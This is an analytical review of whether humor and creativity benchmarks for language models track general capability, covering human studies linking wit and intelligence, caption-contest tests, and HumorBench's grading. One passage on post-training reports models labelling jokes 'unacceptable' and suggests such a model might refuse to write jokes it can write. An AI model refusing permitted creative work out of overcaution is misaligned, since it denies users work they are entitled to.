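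Skeptics offer several explanations for why a model's jokes might get good ratings that don't involve general capability, and the most developed concerns taste. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe the system that won the English and Chinese parts of a joke-writing contest for programs. It had existing models write fifty candidate jokes for each prompt, and a second program, trained on people's choices between jokes, picked the one to enter. They argue that a human verdict on a joke is a sample from a range of preferences, not a fact about the joke. In their view, current models can easily produce plausible candidates, and the hard part is knowing which one a given audience will like.

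Tikhonov and Ivanov found that preferences carry over only partly from one audience to another. A predictor trained on Reddit votes did barely better than chance at predicting the choices of two other groups of raters. But those groups were also judging different kinds of joke, so differences in taste don't fully explain the failure. They also found that some qualities, such as a clear punchline, mattered to every group.

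If choosing the jokes is the hard part, the person who chooses them deserves much of the credit. Christian Hempelmann, a computational linguist who studies humor, told Undark that Witscript's success with live audiences was partly due to Toplyn, who wrote the program's prompts and picked the funniest of the dozens of jokes it produced. Toplyn agrees that a person must decide what is funny and that the choice takes knowledge of both the audience and the performer. He also selected the best of his own jokes, so the comparison with Witscript was fair as a contest between writers, but it was a poor test of whether a program can be funny without human help.

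However, the argument from taste only partly weakens the case for LaughBench. Tikhonov and Ivanov agree with its author that predicting the listener's reaction is the hard part, although they use a separate program for this. The disagreement is about how general that skill is. The Koç and Hacettepe researchers' model suggests that a program can learn much of it for one audience through targeted training, which would probably not help with an unrelated subject such as chemistry.

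A comedian's experiment suggests that comic skill might be narrow. Garrett Millerick, a British stand-up, asked a friend who runs an AI company to build a copy of him from 15 years of his material. Millerick (2026), *Could AI replace me?*, calls the result "terrifyingly good". Royal Institution's *Comedy vs AI* (2026) describes how he then competed against it every night at the Edinburgh Fringe, and a review in The List's *Garrett Millerick* found it both impressive and disturbing. Millerick had never wanted to write with a chatbot because the jokes would lack his voice, experiences and outlook, but the clone's material draws on all three. Its success is good evidence that a model can master one performer's style, but little evidence of its other abilities. The clone's builders presumably started from a capable general model, though, and a weaker one might have learned much less from the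 same recordings.

Professional wit may depend heavily on memory. Elson discusses the entertainer Rudi Carrell, who seemed to joke effortlessly but drew on a store of carefully rehearsed phrases and puns. Language models have a much larger store than any comedian, which makes it puzzling, as Elson points out, that their jokes so often disappoint. Comedians must therefore also be good at selecting or adapting what they remember.

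Memorization is a more serious problem for the standard creativity tests. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) notes that these tests are widely available, so their items have probably entered training data. Researchers found GPT-3 reproducing answers from psychology journals and test manuals. If a model recalls an unusual use for a brick from a scoring guide, anyone who hasn't read the guide will think the answer is original.

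Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, can also change the scores. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) found that models asked to explain jokes sometimes added that the humor was "unacceptable", as if this were a fact. A model with that habit might refuse to write a joke that it is able to write. Schapiro and colleagues, however, found that instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, raised scores on the Divergent Association Task, though it sharply reduced the variety of words that models used when they took the test repeatedly.

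Hempelmann raises an objection that would apply even to a model that was original, unprompted and reliably funny. He told Undark that people use humor to explore an idea without committing to it, or to test whether someone shares their values while leaving room to say they were only joking. A model does not do this, he said, because "it won't have the same human needs." He is probably right that a joke written to order lacks this social purpose. But his objection is to calling the model's output genuine humor, and a test can measure capability even if the test-taker has no personal stake in the answers.

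Together, these explanations can account for almost any result. A skeptic can say that a funny model learned the genre and that post-training made an unfunny one cautious. For their view to be more than a list of possible excuses, skeptics have to predict which scores will change and when.

### What a better mathematician should do

Suppose a lab trains a model further on mathematics and changes nothing else, and the new version is much better at problems with no published solutions. The table shows how its other scores should change if each view is right. Narad and colleagues come closest to making such a forecast, since they argue that progress in technical reasoning carries over to explaining jokes. The other entries are inferences from each side's arguments.

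| View | Explanations of jokes | New jokes | Lists of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being funny takes general intelligence | Better | Funnier | Better |
| Only comprehension is a fair test | Better | No prediction, because ratings depend on the audience | No prediction, because there are no right answers |
| Creativity is a separate ability | Better, because explaining relies mostly on reasoning | A little better, in step with the lists | A little better, in step with the jokes |
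| Scores mostly reflect taste, genre, memory or post-training | Better only where the joke follows a familiar pattern, if at all | No funnier without training on humor or an audience's preferences | No more original |

*Sense and Sensibility*, a Substack essay on AI and comedy, supports the skeptical forecast for jokes. It accepts that language models proved new theorems in 2026 but argues that good new jokes would require dedicated training because humor has no axioms to build on.

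If a model got better at mathematics and at explaining jokes but not at writing them, that would count against the view that being funny takes general intelligence. A defender of LaughBench could reply that the mathematical gains came from memory, but not if the problems were new. The result would fit the view that only comprehension tests can be trusted, and it would also fit the skeptics' view if the explanations improved only for familiar kinds of joke. With real models, improvement in all three abilities would be harder to interpret, because labs rarely change only one thing between releases.

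The views therefore disagree about questions that researchers can investigate. One is whether funny people tend to be more intelligent, which LaughBench relies on. Another is whether creativity tests predict what people go on to create, which skeptics doubt even before the tests are applied to machines. The views also differ on how closely humor and creativity scores follow general capability across many models, and on whether the scores still predict anything once a researcher controls for that capability. The view of Beaty and colleagues depends on the scores still predicting something.

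The argument from taste would be much weaker if different audiences, and the language models that often replace them as judges, ranked joke writers in the same order. The argument from memory would weaken if models did as well on jokes and puzzles too new to be in their training data as on older ones. The most direct test is still to train a model to be funny, an idea that came up under the LaughBench post.

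## Whether funny and creative people are more intelligent

LaughBench supports its case with the claim that professional comedians have well-above-average IQs. Psychologists have found more broadly that funnier people are more intelligent on average, but the link is loose. Galloway's 1994 review, *Psychological Studies of the Relationship of Sense of Humor to Creativity*, found conflicting results, possibly because studies differed in how they measured humor and intelligence and in whom they tested. The main studies since then have all found a positive link, but its size still varies widely, partly for the same reasons.

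### Asking students to be funny

In the usual experiment, people write something funny on request and strangers rate it. In *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males* (2011), Greengross and Miller gave 400 University of New Mexico students three cartoons from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest and ten minutes to write as many captions as they could. Six student judges rated each caption from 1 to 7 without knowing who had written it. They found most captions not funny at all, so the researchers used only each judge's favorite caption from each student for each cartoon.

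The students also took a vocabulary test and a short form of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which a person picks the piece that completes an abstract pattern. Humor scores correlated at 0.38 with vocabulary and 0.25 with Raven's. Effort or speed may explain some of these correlations, because students who write more captions have more chances to write a good one.

Howrigan and MacDonald (2008), in *Humor as a Mental Fitness Indicator*, tested a wider range of humor. Their 185 students in California invented profiles for strangers in photographs, answered questions such as which animal they would least like to be, and drew funny pictures of penguins, politicians and other subjects. The combined humor score correlated at 0.29 with Raven's matrices. The two pages of drawings correlated with the matrices at 0.18 and 0.23, which suggests that the link isn't only due to verbal skill. Controlling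 for personality, age, height and a few other traits reduced the overall correlation to 0.20. Height also correlated with humor at 0.22, perhaps because the men were taller and the judges found them funnier, so a correlation of this size doesn't by itself make a trait a good test of humor.

*Clever People* (Christensen, Silvia and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study. In it, 270 students, 86% of them women, captioned cartoons, finished jokes such as "Wow, that food was so bad…" and defined odd phrases such as "yoga bank" and "cereal bus". Three judges rated the answers. The students also took eleven tests of three mental abilities: reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, vocabulary, and retrieval, which is how quickly a person can call words to mind. Humor correlated at 0.22 with reasoning, 0.49 with vocabulary, 0.38 with retrieval, and 0.51 with general intelligence, the factor common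 to all three abilities.

That last figure is much higher than the earlier ones partly because Christensen and colleagues corrected for measurement error. Random error in either of two scores pulls their correlation toward zero. If a test's reliability is the share of variation in its scores that isn't random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

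Christensen and colleagues estimated the reliability of their caption scores at 0.45, which is a lower bound, and Howrigan and MacDonald cite reliabilities around 0.7 for a short form of Raven's. With those two tests, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.45 × 0.7), or about 0.28. Much of the disagreement between 0.3 and 0.5 could therefore come from how researchers handled measurement error. Greengross and Miller also ran a corrected analysis, which gave correlations of 0.67 for men and 0.51 for women, but they had only two intelligence tests, and vocabulary dominated the combined measure.

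The corrected figures describe the underlying abilities, while the uncorrected ones describe what a short test can show about one person. Anyone using jokes as a test has to work with the lower, uncorrected figures or use many more jokes and judges.

### Words, recall and openness

Whenever researchers measured both, vocabulary predicted funniness better than abstract reasoning did. In a study by Kellner and Benedek, as reported by Christensen and colleagues, caption ratings correlated at 0.37 with vocabulary and only 0.13 with reasoning. A large vocabulary would help because a writer who can replace "fighting" with "scuffling" or "a bout of fisticuffs" has more ways to make a sentence funny.

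Christensen and colleagues then separated what all the intelligence tests had in common from what was specific to each kind. The common factor had an effect of 0.47 on humor. Retrieval, which they measured by having people name as many animals, jobs or synonyms for "hot" as they could in a minute, added 0.20. Reasoning had no detectable effect beyond the common factor. Vocabulary overlapped so much with the common factor that they could not estimate its separate effect, which they give as one reason the common factor's effect was so large.

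These results are a problem for LaughBench, which uses jokes rather than mathematics because a model can do well in mathematics by remembering past problems. In people, the best predictors of a funny caption include knowing many words and recalling them quickly, and both are forms of memory. A large vocabulary may also be a sign of good reasoning in people, who plausibly learn most words by working out their meanings from context. This argument is much less convincing for a program that has read more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

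Humor ability is also related to openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity, imagination and interest in new ideas. *Ha Ha?* (Nusbaum, Silvia and Beaty, 2017) reports that openness predicted humor ability in three groups of students, with effects of 0.48, 0.54 and 0.36, while being outgoing made almost no difference in the first two groups. Openness may therefore matter about as much as general intelligence. Howrigan and MacDonald found a weaker effect of 0.14, too small to distinguish from chance, after controlling for intelligence and other traits. Differences in statistical method may again explain part of the gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of Individual Differences in Humor Production and Personality*, Nusbaum found that the size of the openness effect depended on how researchers modeled humor ability, but not on how many tasks or raters they used.

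The instructions to judges might also account for part of the result. Nusbaum and colleagues asked judges to give high ratings to answers that seemed unusual, funny and clever, which favors people who are clever or open to new ideas. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Howrigan and MacDonald left "funny" undefined and still found a correlation with intelligence.

### Schoolchildren and comedians

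A Turkish study reports a far stronger link than any of these. Arslan, Sak and Atesgoz (2021), in *Are more humorous children more intelligent?*, had 217 pupils, mostly aged 10 to 12, write dialogue for ten cartoons. Five cartoonists and two teachers of humor rated how funny each answer was and how well it fitted the drawing. The researchers dropped one of the seven raters, whose scores were very inconsistent. The combined score for funniness and fit correlated with general intelligence at 0.82, and funniness alone at 0.81.

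The researchers suggest several explanations for the correlation of 0.82, including the unusually wide range of ability in their sample. IQs ran from 74 to 155, and 51 of the pupils attended a center for gifted children. A wide range raises correlations, but not enough to explain this one. The standard adjustment to an ordinary spread of IQs lowers it only to about 0.74.

Overlap between the tests is a more promising explanation. The intelligence test included verbal analogies, and both analogies and captions require a child to find a link between things that seem unrelated. Arslan and colleagues also suggest that Turkish culture especially values humor with a rational point, as in the folk tales about Nasrettin Hoca, who solves problems by wit. If so, their judges may have rewarded reasoning more than American students would. Differences in writing skill, which are large at that age, could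 also have affected both scores. The study is good evidence that the link can be strong among children, but we can't infer much from it about how strong the link is among adults.

Comedians are the opposite case, since nearly all of them are funny. *Personality traits, intelligence, humor styles, and humor production ability* (Greengross, Martin and Miller, 2012) compared 31 stand-up comedians with 400 students and found that the comedians had larger vocabularies. This gives some support to LaughBench's remark about comedians, although a vocabulary test measures only part of IQ. However, Greengross (2009) found that intelligence correlated with the funniness of captions among students but not among comedians. Practice and stagecraft may matter more once someone is good enough to perform for a living. The sample may also have been too small to show a correlation, since with 31 people it has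 to reach about 0.36 before researchers can confidently distinguish it from zero.

### How much a correlation of 0.3 reveals

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The uncorrected studies of adults typically find a correlation of 0.3 between humor and intelligence scores, so the two share 9% of their variation. The other 91% of the variation in humor scores is associated with other things, such as openness, practice, mood and the judges' tastes.

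Another way to understand the number is to pick two people at random and ask how often the funnier one is also the more intelligent. If both scores follow bell curves in the usual way, the answer is

probability = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For *r* = 0.3 this comes to 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or about 0.60. The funnier person is the more intelligent one six times in ten, when a coin toss would be right five times in ten.

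| Study | Humor compared with | Correlation | Shared variation | Funnier person is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greengross and Miller | Raven's matrices | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Howrigan and MacDonald | Raven's matrices | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Greengross and Miller | Vocabulary | 0.38 | 14% | 62% |
| Christensen and colleagues | General intelligence, corrected for error | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Arslan and colleagues | General intelligence, children | 0.82 | 67% | 81% |

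Even exceptional wit is a weak predictor of one person's intelligence. Someone funnier than about 98% of people is two standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3 and an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that person's expected IQ is 100 + 0.3 × 2 × 15, or 109. About two thirds of people that funny would have IQs between 95 and 123. A large group of very funny people would reliably have a higher average IQ than the public, but LaughBench evaluates one model at a time. "By no means is this saying humor is intelligence," Howrigan cautioned about his results in University of Colorado Boulder's *Survival of the funniest*.

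### Getting jokes and enjoying them

Intelligence seems to help people understand jokes without making them laugh more. In *Umorismo e intelligenza* (2020), members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, understood a set of 20 jokes better than the other participants but found them less amusing overall. Some people also enjoyed jokes they hadn't fully understood. *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* found no relationship between 56 people's estimated intelligence and how funny they found its material. These results support treating comprehension and appreciation separately, as Narad and colleagues do for models.

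Self-reported humor is a poor substitute for tested humor. *Broadening Humor* compared eight self-reported humor styles, including nonsense, irony and sarcasm, with scores on an intelligence test. Only wit correlated with tested verbal intelligence, at 0.19. Wit correlated more strongly, at 0.48, with people's ratings of their own verbal intelligence, so people who consider themselves witty also tend to consider themselves better with words than their test scores justify.

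### From unusual uses to creative achievement

Divergent thinking has been studied much more than humor, with similar results. Across 112 studies of 34,610 people, those with higher intelligence scores tended to do better on divergent-thinking tests. Schapiro and colleagues put the correlation at up to 0.37. Based on a small number of studies, Christensen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may matter more than vocabulary for metaphors and for thinking of unusual uses for objects, while vocabulary may matter more for jokes. Retrieving ideas from memory seems to help with all three.

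According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to some level, often put at an IQ of about 120, after which additional intelligence makes little difference. Jauk and colleagues reported new support for it in 2013, using a method that finds the level from the data instead of assuming it. If humor worked this way, jokes would be least useful for comparing the most capable people. The Turkish pupils don't fit that pattern, since the correlation between humor and intelligence was 0.08 among those with IQs from 116 to 129 but 0.59 among those at 130 or above. These groups had only 32 and 38 children, so the correlations are too uncertain to show whether humor has such a threshold.

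For applying creativity tests to machines, it matters more whether the tests predict creative work in people. Schapiro and colleagues review the evidence for the Divergent Association Task, in which a person names ten unrelated nouns. Its scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternate Uses Task. In meta-analyses, Alternate Uses scores correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's reports of their own creative achievements, and one study found almost no relationship.

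Combining the two steps weakens the evidence further. If naming unrelated nouns predicts achievement only through what it shares with thinking of unusual uses, the correlation between noun scores and achievement is the product of the two correlations, which is at best 0.51 × 0.22, or 0.11. That is about 1% of shared variation. The true figure could be higher, because the noun test might measure something relevant that the other test misses. Correlations of 0.51 and 0.22 are mathematically compatible with anything from −0.73 to 0.95 between noun scores and achievement, so only a direct comparison can establish the link. Self-reports are also a rough measure of achievement, which depends on opportunity and persistence as well as ideas. Toubia and Berger's ratings of app ideas avoided that problem, but an unusual-uses test still predicted them only weakly.

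Domain specificity, the idea that creative skill depends heavily on the field, may explain part of this weakness. The psychologist John Baer is a leading defender of this view. Beaty and colleagues describe the evidence from large surveys of creative activity as mixed. People who are creative in one field are moderately more likely to be creative in another, but much of the variation is specific to particular fields, including humor. If Baer is right, a test that asks for uses for a brick or a list of unrelated nouns could never predict general creative achievement very well, because people have little general creativity for it to measure.

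Humor seems more unified than that, but skills at different kinds of humor are still only partly related. Nusbaum and colleagues found that students' scores for captions, completed jokes and comic résumés correlated at around 0.4. Christensen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between caption and joke-completion scores. How well a person writes captions is therefore a limited guide even to how well they write other jokes.

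### Why the result may not hold for machines

All of these correlations describe how people differ from one another. People who run fast also tend to jump far because both depend on strong legs, but a car's top speed is no guide to how far it can jump. Intelligence and wit may go together in people because both depend on the same kind of brain, with the same memory limits, and on a similar childhood spent learning to talk. Language models differ for other reasons, such as how much text a company trained them on and what it rewarded afterwards. Correlations between abilities could therefore be weaker or stronger in models than in people.

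Greengross and Miller's evolutionary explanation has the same limitation. They argue that people evolved to find humor attractive because it is a hard-to-fake sign of intelligence in a possible mate. Their evidence that humor helps people attract mates is thin, since humor scores explained only about 3% of the differences in students' reported sexual success. Even if the theory is correct, it applies to people, who have to think of funny remarks with a human brain. A program that can draw on millions of written jokes, or generate hundreds of lines and keep the best, may be able to fake this sign of intelligence.

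Comparing people with machines also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. A person and a machine with equal ability should have the same expected score:

E(*X* | *θ*, person) = E(*X* | *θ*, machine),

where *X* is the test score and *θ* is the ability. If this fails, equal scores can represent very different abilities. Schapiro and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a test such as the Divergent Association Task to claim that models are more creative than people, or less, has already assumed that it measures the same thing in both.

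The digit-span example clearly shows that a correlation between abilities in people can fail to hold in machines. Among the Turkish pupils, verbal short-term memory correlated with the humor score at 0.56, so a teacher who knew only how well each child could remember a short list could make a fair guess at who would write the best captions. Even a cheap computer can repeat a million digits without a mistake, but this doesn't indicate that it can write a funny caption.

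For a similar reason, vocabulary tests probably can't explain why one leading language model is funnier than another. Vocabulary is the best predictor of funniness in people, but these models know nearly every word on the tests that Christensen and colleagues used, so their scores hardly vary.

Measurement invariance matters less when researchers compare models only with other models. The pattern among models may well differ from the one among people, since Beaty and colleagues gave both the same five tasks and found that creativity was more general across domains in the models.

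## Whether stronger models understand jokes better

More intelligent people tend to understand jokes better, but they don't tend to enjoy them more. Similarly, language models that reason better seem to explain jokes better, but they are not reliably better at predicting which joke an audience will prefer. Most of the evidence comes from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, which has given researchers millions of captions and reader ratings.

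### The first caption tests

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasovic and colleagues, 2023) built three tasks from 14 years of the contest. In the matching task, a model gets a cartoon and five finalist captions and must pick the one written for that cartoon. For example, "Can you please pass the cow?" goes with a drawing of absurdly large coffee mugs. In the ranking task, the model gets two captions for the same cartoon and must pick the one that was a finalist. In the explanation task, it writes an explanation of why a caption is funny, and judges compare this with one written by a member of the research team.

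The best model working from the images matched 62% of captions correctly, compared with 94% for people. Much of this gap came from the difficulty of reading the drawings. When the researchers supplied written descriptions instead, GPT-4 reached 84.5% after seeing five solved examples. It was further behind people at explaining the jokes, since judges preferred the human explanations more than two thirds of the time.

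Newer models can do the matching task directly from the images. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, correctly matched 83% of captions. An experienced caption writer got every item right, while 21 non-experts scored 53%. The earlier figure of 94% came from three people, two of whom had co-written that earlier study. At matching, o3 is therefore above human level compared with the non-experts, but below it compared with the caption writer or the earlier group.

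Progress has also been uneven. DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 reasoning model, scored 74% from written descriptions of the cartoons in Vural and colleagues' tests. Two years earlier, Hessel and colleagues had recorded 82% for GPT-4 without giving it solved examples. The two teams may have used different prompts and cartoons, and both models' training data could have included some of these public captions.

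### Marking explanations automatically

HumorBench tests only explanation, using about 300 captioned cartoons and an answer key of 499 elements. Narad and colleagues began with 655 elements and had an automatic grader mark sample explanations ten times each. They rewrote or removed elements on which the grader's verdicts varied. This made the marking more consistent, though it may also have removed some of the subtler jokes.

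The grader, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4o, agreed with human experts on 92% of 300 judgments. It passed about 15% of the explanations that missed an element and failed about 6.5% of those that included it. Narad and colleagues conclude that the grader is lenient and that HumorBench scores are upper bounds.

That conclusion holds for weak models but probably not for strong ones. A strong model seldom misses an element, so the grader has few chances to be lenient with it and many chances to fail a good answer. If the error rates are the same for every model, then

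reported score = 0.935 × true score + 0.148 × (1 − true score).

The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true score of about 69%. Above that, the grader's mistakes make the reported score lower than the true one. The top reported score, 87.5% for o3, corresponds to a true score of about 92%, and a model that explained everything perfectly would be scored at 93.5%. These corrections are rough because the rate of wrongful passes varied from 10% for explanations by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 20% for those by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

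Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored about 80%, behind o3. Smaller models generally did worse, and newer versions of a model usually beat older ones. This is consistent with the idea that models understand jokes better as their general capability improves, but newer and larger models differ from older and smaller ones in many other ways.

### What training in reasoning adds

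Comparing two DeepSeek models is more informative, because they share the same design and size. R1, which reasons before answering, scored 79.8%, compared with 72.2% for V3, which answers directly. With 499 elements, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between two equally good models, so this improvement is probably real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80.4% to 83.6% when it could reason briefly before answering, but a gain that small could be due to chance.

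R1's training covered more than technical subjects, so its higher score doesn't show that training on mathematics helps a model understand jokes. Narad and colleagues therefore tested R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason using only problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. R1-Zero clearly outscored V3 and came close to R1. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which Microsoft trained to reason on mathematics and programming, also explained jokes better than the model it was based on.

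If these gains are real, they are evidence against the most skeptical view, but they don't help to choose among the others, because they all predict that stronger models will explain jokes better.

However, R1-Zero and the Phi model print their reasoning as part of the answer. Narad and colleagues graded up to the last 1,000 tokens of each response, several times the 200-word limit, and told the grader not to penalize extra details. A model that writes out four readings of a caption is more likely to mention the right one, even if it settles on another. Grading only the final explanation would show how much of the improvement came from length. The comparison between V3 and R1 is more reliable, since Narad and colleagues report this problem only for the other two models.

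More reasoning does not always help models understand jokes. OpenAI's o-series models and Alibaba's Qwen Plus generally improved when Narad and colleagues let them reason for longer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse once its reasoning limit rose above 1,024 tokens. Most of its answers used only a few hundred tokens, so long reasoning alone does not explain the decline. The researchers have no explanation for it. A joke may need only a short search for the right connection, with little benefit from further reasoning.

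There is some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from word games to reasoning. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on Codenames, a game in which a player gives one clue that links several words on a board. As with the weasel caption, the player must find a connection that fits some meanings and excludes others. The two smallest models improved substantially on reasoning tests but became less creative, while the largest became modestly more creative and reasoned slightly worse. Reasoning evidently overlaps with finding remote connections, but practicing one does not reliably improve the other.

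### Correlations based on a handful of models

Narad and colleagues' most direct evidence about general capability comes from rank correlations between HumorBench and three other tests. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. On LM Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

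The correlations look strong, but their *p*-values reveal how few models lie behind them. A *p*-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two rankings were unrelated. For a rank correlation ρ across *n* models, researchers usually obtain it from

*t* = ρ√((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²)).

The correlation with GPQA Diamond is 0.736 (*p* = 0.024). These figures are consistent with a sample of nine models (*t* = 2.88). The same calculation gives seven models for LM Arena and nine for ARC-AGI.

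With so few models, the true correlation could be very different from the one observed. An approximate 95% confidence interval comes from converting the correlation to *z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and converting back. For GPQA Diamond, *z* is 0.94 and the margin is 1.96/√6, or 0.80, so the interval runs from 0.14 to 1.74 for *z* and from 0.14 to 0.94 for the correlation. HumorBench's ranking of models could therefore nearly match the science test's or have little in common with it.

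| Test compared with HumorBench | Rank correlation | Models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.74 | 9 | 0.14 to 0.94 |
| LM Arena | 0.71 | 7 | −0.08 to 0.95 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.65 | 9 | −0.02 to 0.92 |
| ARC-AGI without o-series models | 0.94 | 6 | 0.56 to 0.99 |

Narad and colleagues emphasize the 0.94 correlation, which leaves out the o-series models because OpenAI had tuned the versions with published ARC-AGI scores for that test. This is a fair reason, since tuning can inflate a score, but the exclusion also removes o3, the best model on HumorBench, and leaves only six models. The rankings of those six on HumorBench and ARC-AGI differ by a single swap between neighbors. Two random orderings of six models would match or reverse each other this closely about one time in 60, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. The correlation of 0.65 with the o-series included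 is still a reasonable estimate, and its interval overlaps heavily with the interval for 0.94.

The sample also mixed small, cheap models with the best available, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. A test can separate weak models from strong ones without being able to rank the strong ones. Narad and colleagues also did not examine whether HumorBench predicts anything beyond general capability, which would take many more than nine models.

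### Picking the caption people prefer

In Hessel and colleagues' ranking task, which involves choosing the funnier of two captions, a model that saw only the captions agreed with the magazine's editors 64.5% of the time. People who also saw the cartoon agreed 64.6% of the time. The same kind of caption-only model scored no better than chance at matching captions to cartoons. A model can therefore identify many of the editors' choices from the wording alone, without understanding how the joke relates to the drawing.

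Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, measured how much the ranking task depends on understanding. They had models compare a caption from readers' top ten with one ranked around 1,000th. About a quarter of the original machine-written cartoon descriptions contained mistakes, including one that described a snake swallowing a calf as a turtle facing a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, raised it to 76%, but adding GPT-4o's own explanations lowered it to 71%.

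They then told models to judge as a particular kind of reader. The best result came from asking GPT-4o to be a female lawyer, which raised its score by three points on 200 comparisons. The researchers tried nine personas on four models, so luck could easily explain the gain. Asking GPT-4o to be Mankoff, who created the contest, made no difference.

Training on readers' choices had a much larger effect. After 5,580 examples, GPT-4o reached 82.4%, up from 67% with prompting alone. Prompting had reached 76% in the earlier experiment with explanations, so the training may have added between six and fifteen points. Without the explanations, the trained model scored 79.4%. Understanding the jokes better therefore added about three points both before and after the training, and most of the remaining improvement came from learning what these readers like.

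General reasoning ability did not help much. The reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 61% and 52%, below GPT-4o's 67%, and o1 scored 69%. Five experts on the contest averaged 78% on similar pairs, and Mankoff, the best of them, scored 85%. The experts presumably understood nearly all the captions, so their errors were mostly disagreements with the crowd.

Newer models also struggle to predict what people find funny. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, play *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards. With ten cards to choose from, the models picked the same card as a human player between 13% and 18% of the time. Picking at random would match 10% of the time, and choosing whichever card was most popular with players would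 match 19% of the time.

The models agreed with one another more often, between 21% and 45% of the time. They shared some tendencies, such as favoring jokes about the body, and some tended to pick cards from a particular place in the list. A formula that used only each card's topic and position, and not the sentence to complete, predicted Grok 4's choice in 36% of rounds. Fettach and colleagues had only one player's choice per round, so they couldn't measure how often two people would agree, and that might not be very often either. But a popularity rule, which involves no understanding of jokes, still did better than all five models because it had information about the audience.

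Zhou and colleagues argue that learning how people's preferences work is an essential part of general intelligence, which would make appreciation a fair test after all. A capable assistant should indeed be able to work out what different people will enjoy, but a model that needs thousands of examples from one magazine's readers has not shown that ability. A better test would give the model a few choices made by an unfamiliar audience and measure how well it predicts the rest.

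### Teaching a model the steps of a joke

Vural and colleagues, the Koç and Hacettepe researchers who worked with Mankoff, tried to teach models the reasoning as well as the preferences. Their method, Incongruity-Resolution Supervision, is a three-part training program based on the two-stage theory of jokes.

1. The model reads material about cartoon humor, including caption writers' discussions and editors' advice.
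2. It studies worked solutions that describe a scene, identify what is odd about it and test which caption makes sense of the oddity.
3. It practices on caption questions and receives rewards for correct answers. When the answer is right, it can earn more for reasoning that refers to the important details of the drawing and follows good caption-writing style.

One worked solution is about an annoyed man pointing at a giant amoeba in an airplane seat. Four of the captions don't fit, so its answer is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats."

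The researchers applied the method to three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available model that accepts images. The table compares the largest version with o3 and with people. Guessing would score 20% on matching and 50% on the other tasks.

| | Matching a caption to a cartoon | Finalist or non-finalist | Top 10 or about 1,000th | 30s or 300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 56% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
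| Qwen after training | 69% | 76% | 63% | 51% |
| o3 | 83% | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| 21 non-experts | 53% | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| Expert caption writer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

After training, Qwen was much better than o3 at recognizing finalists, but o3 was still far better at matching, the task that most clearly requires understanding. This suggests that the tasks depend on more than one ability, and that o3 is better at working out jokes while the trained Qwen has learned more about what finalists look like. Qwen doesn't seem to have learned readers' tastes in general. It did worse than o3 at choosing between a caption readers had ranked near the top and one ranked around 1,000th, and training barely improved its performance on the closest pairs.

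The expert's results also show that a person can understand jokes without sharing the crowd's preferences. The expert got every finalist question right, possibly with some help from memory, but agreed with the crowd on only 40% of the closest pairs, which is below chance. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts value originality and craft, while crowds prefer something more accessible.

The researchers tested the parts of the training separately on the smallest model to find out which mattered. Its matching score was 43% before training and 60% after all three parts. The worked solutions alone raised it to 47%, and practice with rewards alone raised it to 57%. Vural and colleagues call the worked solutions the main source of improvement, but practice with rewards appears to have contributed more, based on these figures. Learning about humor and studying the solutions added only three points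 to the matching score on top of that practice, but more than five points to the score for picking finalists.

The best evidence that the training improved reasoning comes from cartoons outside the contest. On YesBut, a set of two-panel cartoons built around contradictions, the smallest model improved from 43% to 75% at identifying the underlying message and from 29% to 63% at choosing a title. Learning which captions become *New Yorker* finalists is unlikely to produce gains that large. However, the training also gave the model extensive practice at comparing options and answering in a fixed format, which could help with any multiple-choice test. Training a second copy on multiple-choice questions unrelated to humor would show how much of the gain came from that practice. The researchers also didn't test whether the model improved at anything besides humor, so the experiment can't show whether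 learning to understand jokes makes a model more capable in general.

### Too few points left at the top

The leaderboard on the *HumorBench* website (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) dates from July 2025, before any of the leading models of 2026 existed. Even then, if a perfect model would score about 93.5%, o3 was only six points short. Two models near the top of the scale must differ by almost four points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The full test therefore has room for perhaps one model clearly better than o3, and it could not reliably rank several such models.

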